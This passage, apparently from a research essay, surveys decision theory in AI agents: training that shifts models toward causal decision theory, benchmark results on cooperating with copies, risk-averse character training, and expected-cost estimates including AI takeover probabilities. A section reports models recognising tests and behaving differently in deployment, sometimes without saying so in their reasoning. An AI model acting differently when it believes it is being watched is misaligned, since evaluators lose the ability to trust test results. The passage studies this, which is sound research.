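One participant answered that self-improvement can lead to different decision theories. CDT turns into Son-of-CDT, not FDT, so developers may have to supply the right decision theory just as they must supply the right goals. Another compared decision theories to values, because sufficiently intelligent beings need not end up with the same one. A third found this extremely unlikely and suggested that greater intelligence reliably leads agents to cooperate with their copies. The reply was that CDT agents will rewrite themselves to cooperate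 only with copies that the rewrite can affect, which excludes a twin too far away for any signal to reach.

The third participant then compared decision theory to probability. People who start with different beliefs usually come to agree as they see the same evidence, but someone who gives the truth a probability of zero never will. Similarly, most minds might end up using decision theories from one class, all of which agree with each other. The participant admitted that nobody has studied the question properly.

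The case of the copy suggests that both sides are partly right. A CDT agent and an EDT agent that can rewrite themselves beforehand will both cooperate with a copy that someone makes later. If the copy already exists, they disagree even though both know all the facts, so no further evidence could resolve the disagreement. In such cases, decision theories behave like values. How much this matters in practice depends on how many copies and leaked versions of an agent were made before it could first change itself. Because of the usual order of training and release, that number is large.

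Agents can't settle which decision theory to use just by adopting whichever performs best. Clifton and a co-author argue that "winning" offers very little guidance in choosing between CDT, EDT and logical decision theory, because either a very wide range of choices counts as winning or the standard depends on assumptions that the agent's goals don't supply. An AI that compared payoffs would still have to decide whether to vary only the act or the whole decision procedure. Greene found that this choice underlies the stalemate over Newcomb's problem.

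Developers might instead start with a good procedure and hope that the agent keeps it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents preserve their properties as they change, which they call tiling. Löb's theorem was an obstacle in earlier work on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard. Stuart Armstrong noted that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues sketch positive results for several versions of updateless decision theory. But *Embedded Agency* points out that updateless choice only makes sense if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation, and an agent smaller than its world must be able to think of new ones.

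Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed an early version of updateless decision theory, has described a related difficulty in deciding how long to let the agent think before it commits to a plan. The plan may be terrible if the agent thinks too briefly, but thinking for too long can weaken its bargaining position, as in a commitment race. Developers of competing AIs would each have a reason to cut the thinking short.

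Dai would still prefer an AI that works out decision theory for itself, but by doing philosophy rather than applying its current theory to the question. In Retro Blackmail, an agent that only calculates the effects of accepting the patch will decline it, but one that can ask whether those are the right effects to count might reach the same conclusion as its human critics. In a 2019 comment, Dai argued that any decision theory people come up with may have exploitable flaws, so it would be better to use computing power to find them than to act on one theory.

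Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of plan in 2012 because he thought it very unreliable to have an AI compute the answer to a philosophical question that its makers can't answer. Such questions are hard because nobody knows what procedure would give the right answer, and anyone who had the procedure could probably find the answer with little computing power. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses a related worry, that the philosophical competence of AI systems may lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

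Participants also disagreed about why MIRI cared about decision theory. According to one statement of its view, the main reason was that the strange recommendations of CDT and EDT suggested large gaps in the understanding of how decisions work, and had never been a fear that people would build CDT into an AI. The same statement held that it would be fine if an AI came to reason correctly without anyone planning it. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai acknowledges a more personal influence, since he benefited when the field came to treat his existing interest in decision theory as centrally important.

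Dai thinks there is a serious risk that an AI will do the philosophy badly. He worries more that it will make a subtle mistake than that it will settle on CDT or Son-of-CDT. For example, it might simulate another agent for too long and so give that agent a reason to commit first. The AI might well recognise this mistake afterwards, but the other agent would already have committed.

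## What training and tests show about present systems

An agent that doesn't repair its decision procedure keeps the one that training gave it. Training strengthens whatever earned reward, so the way developers calculate reward can favour one decision theory over another, even if they never think about the subject.

### How a learner loses by being predictable

Many reinforcement learning methods are value-based. The learner keeps an estimate of the reward that follows each action in each situation, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose such a learner plays Newcomb's problem many times, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. It takes one box with probability p. The predictor can read p, but she can't foresee the random choice in a particular round, so she fills the opaque box with probability p. The learner's average earnings are:

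- when it takes one box: 10p
- when it takes both: 10p + 1

In the learner's records, two-boxing earns $1 more than one-boxing at every value of p, so the learner gradually lowers p. Its average reward is 9p + 1 dollars per round, which falls from $9.10 when p is 0.9 to $5.50 when p is 0.5, and to $1 when it always takes both boxes. Each comparison it makes is accurate, but like the learner in Casper's example with transparent boxes, it counts only the reward that comes after a choice. Its estimates therefore leave out the way one-boxing made the box more likely to be full.

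The result changes if the predictor can foresee each actual choice. One-boxing then earns $10 and two-boxing $1, and the learner soon learns to take one box. This fits Casper's observation that a learner tends toward EDT if it learns only from what its own choices earned. A supplier who has rented a copy of a purchasing agent is closer to the first case. She can find out how often the agent accepts a certain offer, but if it chooses with some randomness, she can't know what it will do today.

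James Bell and three colleagues studied learners of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* summarises their result as showing that value-based learners can converge only to ratifiable policies and may fail to converge to the best policy. A policy is ratifiable if its actions still look best once the predictor expects them. One-boxing isn't ratifiable in the first case above, because a learner that the predictor expects to take one box would earn $1 more by taking both.

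A learner may not settle on a policy. Suppose Death reads the traveller's policy and waits in whichever city she is more likely to visit. A learner that usually stays in Damascus will find that staying is fatal and fleeing to Aleppo is safe, so it starts to flee. Death then moves to Aleppo, and staying becomes the better choice. The only ratifiable policy is to choose almost at random, but a learner that always takes the action with the higher estimated value can't follow that policy, so it keeps switching between the two cities.

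A learner that compared whole policies could avoid the first of these losses. If it tried p = 0.4 for a long time and then p = 0.6, it would average $4.60 and then $6.40, which would show that it earns more by one-boxing more often. As with exploration, this works only if the learner keeps to each policy until the predictor has adjusted to it.

### An agent built to choose policies

The infra-Bayesian agent introduced earlier compares candidate policies by their worst-case expected reward. In tests on Newcomb's problem with the same $1 and $10 boxes and with predictors from 50% to 100% accurate, it took one box when the accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was lower, which is the best policy in each case.

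The agent calculated the correct choices from the complete table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which its designers gave it, so it did not have to learn anything. The designers compared it with CDT by argument, without running a CDT agent. They acknowledge that an EDT agent with the same information would have made the same choices. The experiment does show that a program can handle a predictor if its model of the world includes the effect of its policy. It is harder to say how a program would learn that such an effect exists.

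The other experiments concern caution about unknown risks. In one, the agent repeatedly chose between two levers. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An adversary might change both probabilities at any time. The agent always chose the second lever, whose guaranteed minimum is higher. A conventional Bayesian agent that considered all the permitted values equally likely would have made the same choice. The Bayesian agents that did worse had started out certain of one pair of values.

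A second experiment shows the downside of caution more clearly. One lever gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the better lever also occasionally lost the agent 1,000 points. The Bayesian agent started with an estimate of how common risky worlds were, and the infra-Bayesian agent prepared for the worst. The table shows the median regret (how many points an agent lost in expectation compared with the best possible play) and how often a catastrophe happened.

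| Worlds | Bayesian agent's estimate | Bayesian agent | Infra-Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | correct | 9.6 (4%) | 9.6 (4%) |
| 99% risky | 1% risky | 609.6 (65%) | 9.6 (4%) |
| 1% risky | correct | 0.4 (1.5%) | 39.6 (0%) |

Worst-case reasoning protected the agent from a badly mistaken estimate, but where the danger was rare, it led to losses about a hundred times as large as a correct estimate did. A developer would have to decide which of these mistakes is more likely. The agent also works only with small sets of possibilities and single decisions, so it is very different from the systems companies now sell.

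### Training a language model against itself

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning. In a common method, the model answers the same prompt several times, a grader scores each answer, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) describes an experiment that used this method on a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of the model. Each instance got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 2 points and the other lost 1. The experimenters sampled 16 answers at a time and scored each by its average payoff against the other 15.

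Suppose 12 of the 16 cooperate. Each cooperator faces 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and averages 0.47 points, while each defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and averages 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training weakens the reasoning that led to cooperation and strengthens the reasoning that led to defection. With these payoffs, the group's average always equals the share of cooperators, so training lowers that average at every stage until everyone defects and it reaches zero.

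The experimenters applied this to Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using 32 prompts. They stopped after 70 steps, when its behaviour no longer changed. When they then asked it about decision theory in the abstract, it was 3.4 times as likely as before training to say that CDT is correct. On 130 questions about attitudes, 24 answers changed from favouring EDT to favouring CDT, and 2 changed the other way. The model never agreed before training that cooperating with a twin is irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples.

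One commenter who favours FDT thought FDT should probably recommend defection in this set-up too. If so, defecting during the game is poor evidence that the model follows CDT. The abstract answers are better evidence, because the training did not reward the model for its opinions about philosophy.

The experimenters designed the set-up to produce the effect with little effort, and they think a company is very unlikely to train a commercial model on games so similar to the twin's dilemma. Training on more ordinary tasks with several agents might push models toward CDT much less strongly, but there could be far more of it. The experimenters don't know how large the effect would be, and they suspect that developers could override it by training models to have the attitudes the developers want.

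If the experimenters had instead matched each answer against an identical one, cooperation would have earned 1 and defection 0, and the same method would have strengthened cooperation. Choosing a grading scheme because it is easy to run therefore also partly determines how the model will treat its copies.

### Knowing the theory and agreeing with it

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested language models on Newcomb's problem, using questions that language models had written. The models tended to take one box. Perez and colleagues were worried about oversight, since a model that follows EDT might avoid pointing out flaws in a plan written by another instance of itself. But the answers were hard to interpret, because a model that picks one box may have weighed the evidence or may not have understood the problem.

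In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and four co-authors published a dataset, now called DTBench, that deals with this by testing skill and attitude separately. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 handmade multiple-choice questions, most of them original. Of these, 407 have a correct answer and test whether a model understands Newcomb-like problems. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, such as whether it recommends one-boxing. Random guessing gets 40% of the skill questions right.

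The best models now answer nearly all of the test questions about decision theory correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 98%, or about eight mistakes in 407 questions. So ignorance of the theory no longer explains much about what a leading model chooses. The model may still choose badly, because it can calculate perfectly what CDT recommends and also agree with it.

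More skilled models tend to side with EDT more often on the attitude questions. The correlation between skill and attitude is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Part of this correlation could arise because weaker models make more mistakes when they apply EDT, even if all models favor it equally. To check, the dataset's team compared skill and attitude questions about the same scenario. A model's general skill still predicted its attitude after they controlled for how well it understood that scenario.

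Nobody knows what causes this trend. The models may have learned the view from LessWrong, an online forum where FDT and related theories are popular, and some companies may train their models on text that Claude wrote. If so, the agreement between models from different companies has a common origin and is only weak evidence that intelligent systems converge on one theory. The trend suggests that commercial training has not so far pushed models toward CDT as strongly as the Kimi experiment did, or that something else has outweighed that push.

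It is also unclear which theory the models are moving toward. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), a review of Anthropic's published tests of Claude Opus 4.7, objects that the dataset can't identify an agent that follows FDT. Members of the team replied that EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost all of the dataset's questions. Only a few cases, including Parfit's hitchhiker, the letter about termites and counterfactual mugging, distinguish theories that update on what the agent has observed from those that choose a policy in advance.

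One member reviewed the 33 answers on which Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT. Sixteen came from questions that also measured something else. For example, one question was whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her learning program will lead to behavior more like CDT's. Opus 4.7 answered "no" every time, which counted as a vote for CDT, though someone who rejects CDT could easily give the same answer. Of the other 17, EDT and FDT agreed on 13 and differed over observed facts on only two. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 denies that it endorses EDT.

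The attitude score therefore measures how far a model leans away from CDT. It helps somewhat in predicting whether the model would cooperate with a copy. It hardly helps in predicting whether the model would pay for good news or give in to a threat, because EDT and FDT agents act differently in those cases and the dataset has few questions about them.

Answers to famous puzzles narrow this down slightly. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) put Newcomb's problem and the Sleeping Beauty problem to seven models current in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box and gave heads a probability of 1/3. As the title indicates, they also smoke in the smoking lesion problem. One-boxing and smoking together fit either FDT or EDT with the tickle defence. The difference can affect whether an agent loses money, because the bookmaker who reverses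 Casper's bets can exploit an EDT thirder but not an agent that chooses its policy on Sunday. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 samples that the Kimi experimenters took for comparison, but a model that names FDT may not bet as FDT recommends.

### What models do when told that they are alike

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that AI agents dealing with each other often already run on the same family of models, or even on exactly the same system. They tested whether knowing about this similarity leads models to cooperate.

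In one experiment, nine models were given a prisoner's dilemma and told how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with ten samples at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected practically every time. When it did, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Kimi K2.6 was one of the six, so its behavior before any extra training was consistent with its stated preference for theories other than causal decision theory (CDT).

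Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, even 100%, and often reasoned as if it couldn't affect the other player's decision. This is the flaw in CDT described earlier, in a released model. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more as similarity increased, up to 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but above that its cooperation fell back to zero. An evaluator who tested it only against a complete stranger and an exact copy would have seen it defect both times and concluded that similarity had no effect on it.

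With only ten samples per level, a model that defects every time could still have a true cooperation rate as high as 26%. The overall pattern is clear enough for the six models that changed completely, but the exact point at which each one switched is uncertain.

Whether a switch at 60% or 80% is a mistake depends on what the score means. With the payoffs used earlier (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 otherwise), cooperating is better above 75% if the score is the probability that both players make the same choice. If the score is instead the probability m that the other player copies the agent's choice, and the other player otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2m on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better above 50%. Kundu and colleagues found that models usually made the second assumption when they worked out an expected payoff, and occasionally the first.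 The prompt didn't specify which was right, so two models could agree on decision theory and still switch at different scores.

Kundu and colleagues had another model check each chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) for 17 kinds of justification. The models aimed to do well for themselves throughout, and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. As the score rose, the models argued more often that similar reasoners will choose alike, in up to 96% of cases. This is evidence that they cooperated for roughly the reason that EDT and FDT give, and not because they had learned to be nice. Written reasoning may not reflect everything that produced the answer, but here it also fits the largely predictable way the choices changed with the payoffs.

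The models were much less careful about whether the similarity score was reliable. Their responses depended little on which benchmark Kundu and colleagues had used to calculate it, or whether they had used one at all. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on random noise. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models judged similarity for themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently found it very similar to their own.

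This makes a tendency to cooperate with copies easy to exploit. A rival can announce that it is 90% similar, wait for the agent to cooperate, and defect. With the payoffs above, the rival gets 3 instead of 1 and the agent gets nothing. The rival doesn't need to be able to predict the agent or have a copy of its code. Correct decision theory doesn't protect an agent that believes every such claim. The loss comes from a bad belief, but the trick works only on agents that act on similarity, so GPT-5.4 mini would lose nothing to it.

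Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described the same measure as a difference instead of a similarity, although "90% similar" and "10% different" mean the same thing. Cooperation fell in a game with more than two players too. This is at least partly reasonable, since an agent then has to expect several others to choose as it does. If each of three others independently matches it 80% of the time, all three will match it only about half the time.

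### Training an attitude to risk

The experiments so far concern predictors and copies, but *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) addresses how a model handles unlikely but large gains. It follows a proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill to make AI agents averse to risking their own resources. If such an agent had bad aims, it would prefer a modest payment for cooperating with people over a small chance of seizing far more.

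Dhoot and colleagues used a rule called constant absolute risk aversion, under which a gain of x dollars has the utility

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x).

An even chance of $100 is then worth about $38 for certain. Because this utility can never rise above zero, a one-in-a-million chance of a prize is worth at most a hundredth of a cent, however large the prize. The agent therefore would not pay Pascal's mugger.

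But the rule has no lower limit. An agent that followed it literally would pay about $1,600 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing $3,000, so a mugger could exploit the agent by threatening losses instead of promising gains. One of the written descriptions used in the training includes the trait of never giving up a plainly good bet just to avoid a tiny chance of loss. When the possible losses are large, a model can't both have that trait and follow the rule.

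Dhoot and colleagues worked with four models, two from the Qwen family and two from Gemma. To train the disposition, they wrote a short description of a risk-averse character and gave it to a copy of each model. They then trained each model, without the description, to answer as its copy would. The training material was 960 open-ended situations, such as planning a budget or allocating computing time. None of them used the main test's format, a two-option menu with stated probabilities. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models directly on examples in that format.

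In the original, familiar format, the models trained on examples did about as well as the ones trained on a character, so an evaluator who used only that format would have certified the example-trained models as cautious. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for instance by putting the decision inside a larger piece of work or replacing the numbers with words like "likely". On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained version still made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, while the versions trained on examples did so only 46% to 57% of the time. When there was no list of options to choose from, the example-trained versions often staked the whole budget on the gamble.

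The 90% and 95% figures for character training come from the best of twelve versions, so they overstate how well the method works. On the Gemma models, training on examples worked as well as character training or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, and turned down all the favourable gambles in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of caution.

The training also had unintended effects. All four models came to prefer immediate rewards more. On DTBench, agreement with EDT fell somewhat in all four, and agreement with CDT rose in three. Dhoot and colleagues think this shift on DTBench suits their purpose, because an EDT agent with many copies might start accepting gambles that it would refuse if it had none. Such an agent may treat its choice as a sign of what all the copies will choose, and a thousand independent gambles are much less risky in proportion to their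 size than one.

The worry doesn't apply to an agent that follows their formula exactly and cares about the copies' total. Under constant absolute risk aversion, the values of independent gambles add up. If an agent values one even chance of $100 at $38, it values a thousand independent ones at $38,000, so it prefers a certain $40 to one gamble and a certain $40,000 to a thousand. The worry does apply to models that have learned a looser kind of caution, and the mixed test results suggest that the tested models have.

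Together with the Kimi experiment, this is some evidence that decision-theoretic attitudes shift as a side effect of training for something else. Both shifts were toward CDT, but one came from rewarding defection and the other from a description of caution. A developer could hardly have predicted both with a single rule.

### Stated answers and real choices

Nearly all these results are answers to hypothetical situations. Kimi K2.6 loses nothing by answering that it would cooperate with a copy, and the copy may not exist. Its reinforcement training is the exception, because each choice affected the reward used to train it. In that case, the model's opinions changed to match its behaviour. None of the experiments tests the reverse, whether a model that states a strong preference for FDT will still follow it during a long task when defecting would raise its own score.

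The wording of a question can also reverse the answer. After training, Kimi usually called cooperation with a twin irrational, but when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, it said no in all 20 samples. Its reasoning suggests that the mention of LessWrong led it to recall and accept the forum's arguments. In an informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem when asked in the ordinary way, and one box when told to ignore what philosophers think. Answers like these may reflect whose opinion the model has in mind as much as how it would decide in practice, for example when negotiating a delivery with a supplier who mentions neither philosophers nor LessWrong.

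Models also often recognise that they are in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model is aware of being tested or graded at significant rates, and does not always mention this in its written reasoning. Awareness of grading increased during training and was lower in real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 also covers awareness of grading but, unlike the earlier card, has no section on decision theory.

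Suppose a model recognises 90% of an evaluator's tests, and chooses wrongly in 1% of those and in 40% of the rest. The evaluator will measure a failure rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%.

If the model never thinks it is in a test during real use, its failure rate there will be 40%. More tests of the same kind would only make the 4.9% estimate more precise. This can happen even if the model is hiding nothing. An innocent flaw has the same failure rate in tests and in use only if the model decides in the same way in both, and it may not if it recognises a puzzle.

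In one case from the start of Kimi's training, its reasoning about whether to cooperate includes the remark that many such puzzles are "designed to elicit this cooperation when the opponent is a copy". The reasoning then gives a sound argument for cooperating, so the remark may not have affected the choice. But an evaluator who saw only the choice could not tell whether it came from reasoning about how a copy would act or from a guess about what the questioner wanted.

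Comparisons between two versions of a model are less vulnerable to this problem than single scores. If Kimi recognised the puzzles equally often before and after its training, recognition can't explain why its answers moved toward CDT. The same applies to Dhoot and colleagues' comparison of training methods, as long as the model was equally good at spotting tests after each method. A developer can therefore be fairly confident about the direction in which a change in training shifted a model's attitudes, but know very little about how often the model will choose badly in deployment.

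## How large the expected cost is

Knowing which way training has shifted a model's attitudes isn't enough to estimate what a flaw will cost. The expected cost over the whole time an agent is in use is a product,

A × B × C,

where

- A is the chance that the flaw is present when the agent gains wide influence
- B is the chance that, if it is present, a trigger situation brings it out before anyone repairs it
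- C is the share of the value at stake that the agent then loses

The failure rate per decision, q × f, affects the expected cost through B. If an agent gets one decision in a million wrong and makes a million decisions before somebody repairs it, B is about 63%. If the repair comes after half a million decisions, B falls to 39%.

### Disasters, steady losses and missed trades

C can stand for different kinds of loss. When two agents lock themselves into incompatible demands and a war follows, the loss happens once and may be permanent, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the war happens at all. An agent that bargains badly loses a little in each of many deals, so B is close to 100% and C is small.

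Much of a steady loss is only a transfer. In the ultimatum game, a CDT agent that ends up with one cent of the $10 has lost nearly everything to its rival, but the two together still have $10. If they make incompatible demands instead, the $10 is gone. An owner who wants to know what her agent will cost her should count both. Someone asking what the flaw costs the world should count the transfer only to the extent that the rival puts the money to worse use. (If the rival is an AI whose aims are bad for people, that could be all of it.)

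An agent can also miss a trade that would have benefited both sides. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) analyses an extreme case, in which the traders live in parts of the universe that can't affect each other. An agent that promotes the values of distant strangers gets evidence that similar agents elsewhere are promoting its values.

Suppose two such civilisations can each produce 10 units of what they value or 15 units of what the other values. Each gets 10 if both serve themselves and 15 if both serve each other. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so CDT always recommends serving oneself, while EDT recommends serving the other if the two are likely enough to choose alike (here, above 83%). If they are certain to choose alike, two CDT agents forgo a third of what they could have had according to EDT, but neither made a mistake according to CDT. C therefore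 depends on which theory is right, and we can't tell that from the agents' results. The real problem is harder, because the agents don't know who else exists or what they want, and must settle on a compromise without talking.

### Three worked profiles

The inputs in the table below are invented to show how the calculation works. The assistant buys supplies under a spending limit and can't change its own code. The rival agents negotiate for governments and large companies, and can bind their owners to agreements. The single agent has good aims and lasting control over how humanity uses its resources.

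| | A: flaw present | B: trigger before repair | C: share lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded assistant | 50% | 90% | 1% of the value of its work | 0.45% |
| Rival agents, steady losses | 40% | 80% | 1% of what they bargain over | 0.32% |
| Rival agents, a disastrous clash | 40% | 2% | 50% of what they bargain over | 0.40% |
| Single agent with lasting control | 20% | 10% | 50% of the future's value | 1.00% |

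These percentages are shares of very different totals. If the assistant handles $10 billion of purchases a year, 0.45% is $45 million. The 1% in the last row is a share of everything humanity could ever achieve.

The rival agents lose about as much from rare clashes as from everyday bargaining, but their owners would notice only the everyday losses until a clash occurred. Macé and colleagues warn that failures to make compatible demands could lead to conflict between great powers or to a "flash war" set off by AI systems. They also argue that an intelligent AI is not necessarily good at bargaining, which is a reason not to assume that A will fall as agents improve.

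### Which input moves the result most

Doubling any one input doubles the result, so the input that matters most is the one people are least sure of. For the assistant, that is C, the average loss, which could easily be 0.1% or 5%. A and B are already at least 50% and can't rise much. C is also the easiest input to measure, since a company could run two agents that decide differently in the same market. If prices for the same item typically vary by 10%, about 1,600 purchases by each agent would give the company an 80% chance of detecting a 1% difference in the average price.

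For the rival agents, the chance of a clash (B) matters most, and it depends heavily on how long repair takes. If one high-stakes negotiation in 10,000 ends in disaster and the agents conduct 200 before somebody repairs them, B is 2%. If they conduct 5,000, B is 39% and the expected loss from clashes is nearly 8%.

Estimates for the single agent can differ enormously. An optimist might put A at 5%, B at 0.1% and C at 1%, while a pessimist might put them at 50%, 50% and 100%. The optimist's expected loss is 0.00005% and the pessimist's is 25%, 500,000 times as much. They disagree most about B, by a factor of 500. Someone who thinks the pessimist has a 5% chance of being right should expect a loss of about 1.25%, almost all of it from the pessimist's scenario.

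Multiplying averages can also give a badly wrong estimate, because the inputs tend to rise and fall together. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, discusses a similar difficulty. Christiano is fairly optimistic about AI because he sees several "saving throws", any of which might prevent disaster. There may be no real problem, ordinary effort may be enough to handle it, researchers may solve it on paper in advance, or people may choose not to build systems that would destroy what they value. If each of these four fails half the time, independently, all four fail 6% of the time. But as he notes, incompetent people are likely to fail at several of them. Suppose people are careless in half of all possible worlds, where each saving throw fails 90% of the time, and careful in the other half, where each fails 10% of the time. Each still fails half the time on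 average, but all four now fail together 33% of the time. Estimates for decision-theoretic flaws have the same problem, since a developer careless enough to leave one in will probably also be slow to notice the losses.

No estimate is yet based on measured frequencies. Researchers have measured what models say about decision theory and how they play small games, but A concerns agents that have much wider influence and may have been trained differently. Nobody has published a count of how often agents in use meet a predictor or a copy, and triggers that appear only once an agent has great power cannot be counted yet. No disaster of this kind has happened, so there is no record of how much harm one does.

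### When every copy has the same flaw

Suppose 1,000 agents each manage a thousandth of an economy, and each has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, about 100 agents will be flawed, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. If the agents are copies of one model, there is a 90% chance that none is flawed and a 10% chance that all are. The expected number of flawed agents is 100 in both cases. But if a society can rebuild after losing a tenth of its economy and can't after losing all of it, only the shared flaw threatens to ruin it permanently.

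A shared flaw is also more attractive to exploit. If it costs $1 million to find a way to exploit one agent, and each flawed agent yields $5,000, nobody will bother to study agents that all have different flaws. If 1,000 agents share a flaw, an exploiter can make $4 million after costs. The agents' owners may not notice, because if every agent overpays, the inflated price looks like the market price.

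On the other hand, a developer who understood one failure well could repair all 1,000 copies. This helps if triggers come one at a time, since the first failure serves as a warning, but not if an exploiter sends every copy the same offer on the same day.

### What the published numbers measure

Very few people have published relevant figures, and most of those figures measure something else. Christiano gave estimates in the 2019 conversation and in an interview with Filan (2021). *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks down a longer list he published in 2023.

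| Who | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey, 2017 | 20%, then 10% | credence that a mature theory of reasoning and decision-making would significantly help people build aligned AI |
| Cohen, 2018 | above 99% | chance of a good outcome from a superintelligent causal decision theorist with good aims |
| Christiano, 2019 | 10% | expected loss of the future's value through failure to align AI |
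| Christiano, 2021 | 10–20% | the same |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | probability of an AI takeover |
| Christiano, 2023 | 15% | probability of irreversibly messing up the future in some way other than takeover or mass death |

Cohen's figure comes closest to an estimate of the loss. He assumed that the flaw is present, so A is 100%, and claimed that the chance of disaster is then below 1%. The last row of the worked profiles has a 10% chance of losing half the future's value if the flaw is present. If such a loss counts as a disaster, that chance is at least ten times what Cohen would accept. However, he asked only whether the outcome would be what he called an "existential win", and a future that lost several percent of its value through poor bargaining might still be one.

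Dewey's percentages in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* don't measure loss. His 20% assumed that MIRI's theoretical programme reached maturity while others did relatively little alignment research. He lowered it to 10% when he allowed for a reasonable amount of other research, and he considered 10% the figure that should guide decisions. He put the chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI systems at roughly 25%, and the chance that other research was more promising, especially training AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback, at roughly 75%. Decision theory was only one of the programme's four topics. The others were how an agent should learn about a world it is part of, how it should handle uncertainty about mathematics, and how it can trust agents more powerful than itself.

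Suppose failure to align AI reduces the future's value by 10%, as Christiano guessed. If a mature theory has a 10% chance of helping, and would halve this loss if it did, then completing the theory is worth 10% × 10% × ½ = 0.5% of the future's value. Most of that value would come from preventing bad aims.

Christiano's 10% does not cover the flaws discussed here, because he counted only cases in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that is not even trying to. An agent with good aims and a bad decision procedure is still trying to do what people want. He also called the number made up and "kind of random", and asked readers to treat his 2023 percentages as having half a significant figure.

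### Whether one flaw can cost 10%

Christiano has argued that few things can each reduce the future's expected value by 10%. If 100 things did, only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the value would be left, or about one part in 38,000. One should therefore start out doubting that any particular problem, including one in decision theory, has so large an effect.

When the Alignment Newsletter summarised the argument, a reader asked why anyone should assume that the future isn't that bleak. The reply was that one need only think there is a reasonable chance that it isn't. Suppose half of all possible worlds are robust and worth 1, and half are fragile, with 100 problems that each remove 10% of the remaining value. The robust worlds then hold nearly all the expected value. Solving one problem raises a fragile world's value from 0.0000266 to 0.0000295, which increases the overall expected value by only about one part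 in 340,000.

Another reader objected that Christiano's argument shows where the value is, not what is likely to happen. For someone falling from a 90-storey building, most of the expected utility may lie in the unlikely case where there is a net below. That is a reason to plan for the net, but the person will almost certainly die. The objection seems right. In the decision theory example, there is a 50% chance of living in a world where bad decision theory causes a 10% loss, even though fixing it would add almost nothing to expected value. Christiano's argument can help somebody decide what to work on, but it can't show that a flaw will probably do little harm.

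In an online exchange with Wei Dai, Christiano guessed that deficiencies in the best available philosophy reduce the future's value by 1–2% per "doubling", a unit of progress that may take less and less calendar time. Dai objected that such losses add up over tens of doublings. Over 30 doublings, a 1% loss each time removes 26% of the value, and a 2% loss removes 45%. Dai also objected that Christiano had left out the damage from people who don't act on the best philosophy available, which AI could make worse by locking in their mistakes.

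Dai thought that the question of how to divide resources between saving, consumption and altruism could probably justify an expected loss estimate above 10% on its own. He thought it very likely that learning his true values would change his own allocation by at least 10%. He also said that whoever saves and invests most may end up controlling most of the universe. Christiano replied that this is one of a very large number of influences on the future, and that if each caused such a large loss, there would probably be nothing left.

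Another participant in effect pointed out that a 10% change in allocation need not mean a 10% loss. Suppose two uses of resources complement each other, so that value is proportional to the square root of the product of their shares. The best split is then 50–50, and a 60–40 split loses only 2%. If only one use has any value, moving a tenth of all resources away from it loses the full 10%. Dai acknowledged that a strong argument would require working through many such scenarios, which he didn't attempt. The exchange was about philosophy in general, so neither side's number is an estimate for decision theory.

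Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that a single flaw could remove much of the value of an otherwise wonderful future, and they include "wrong decision theory" in their list of such flaws. For example, the correct decision theory might recommend trading with distant civilisations in the way Treutlein describes, but future generations might never try it or might do it badly. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't estimate the loss from this flaw separately.

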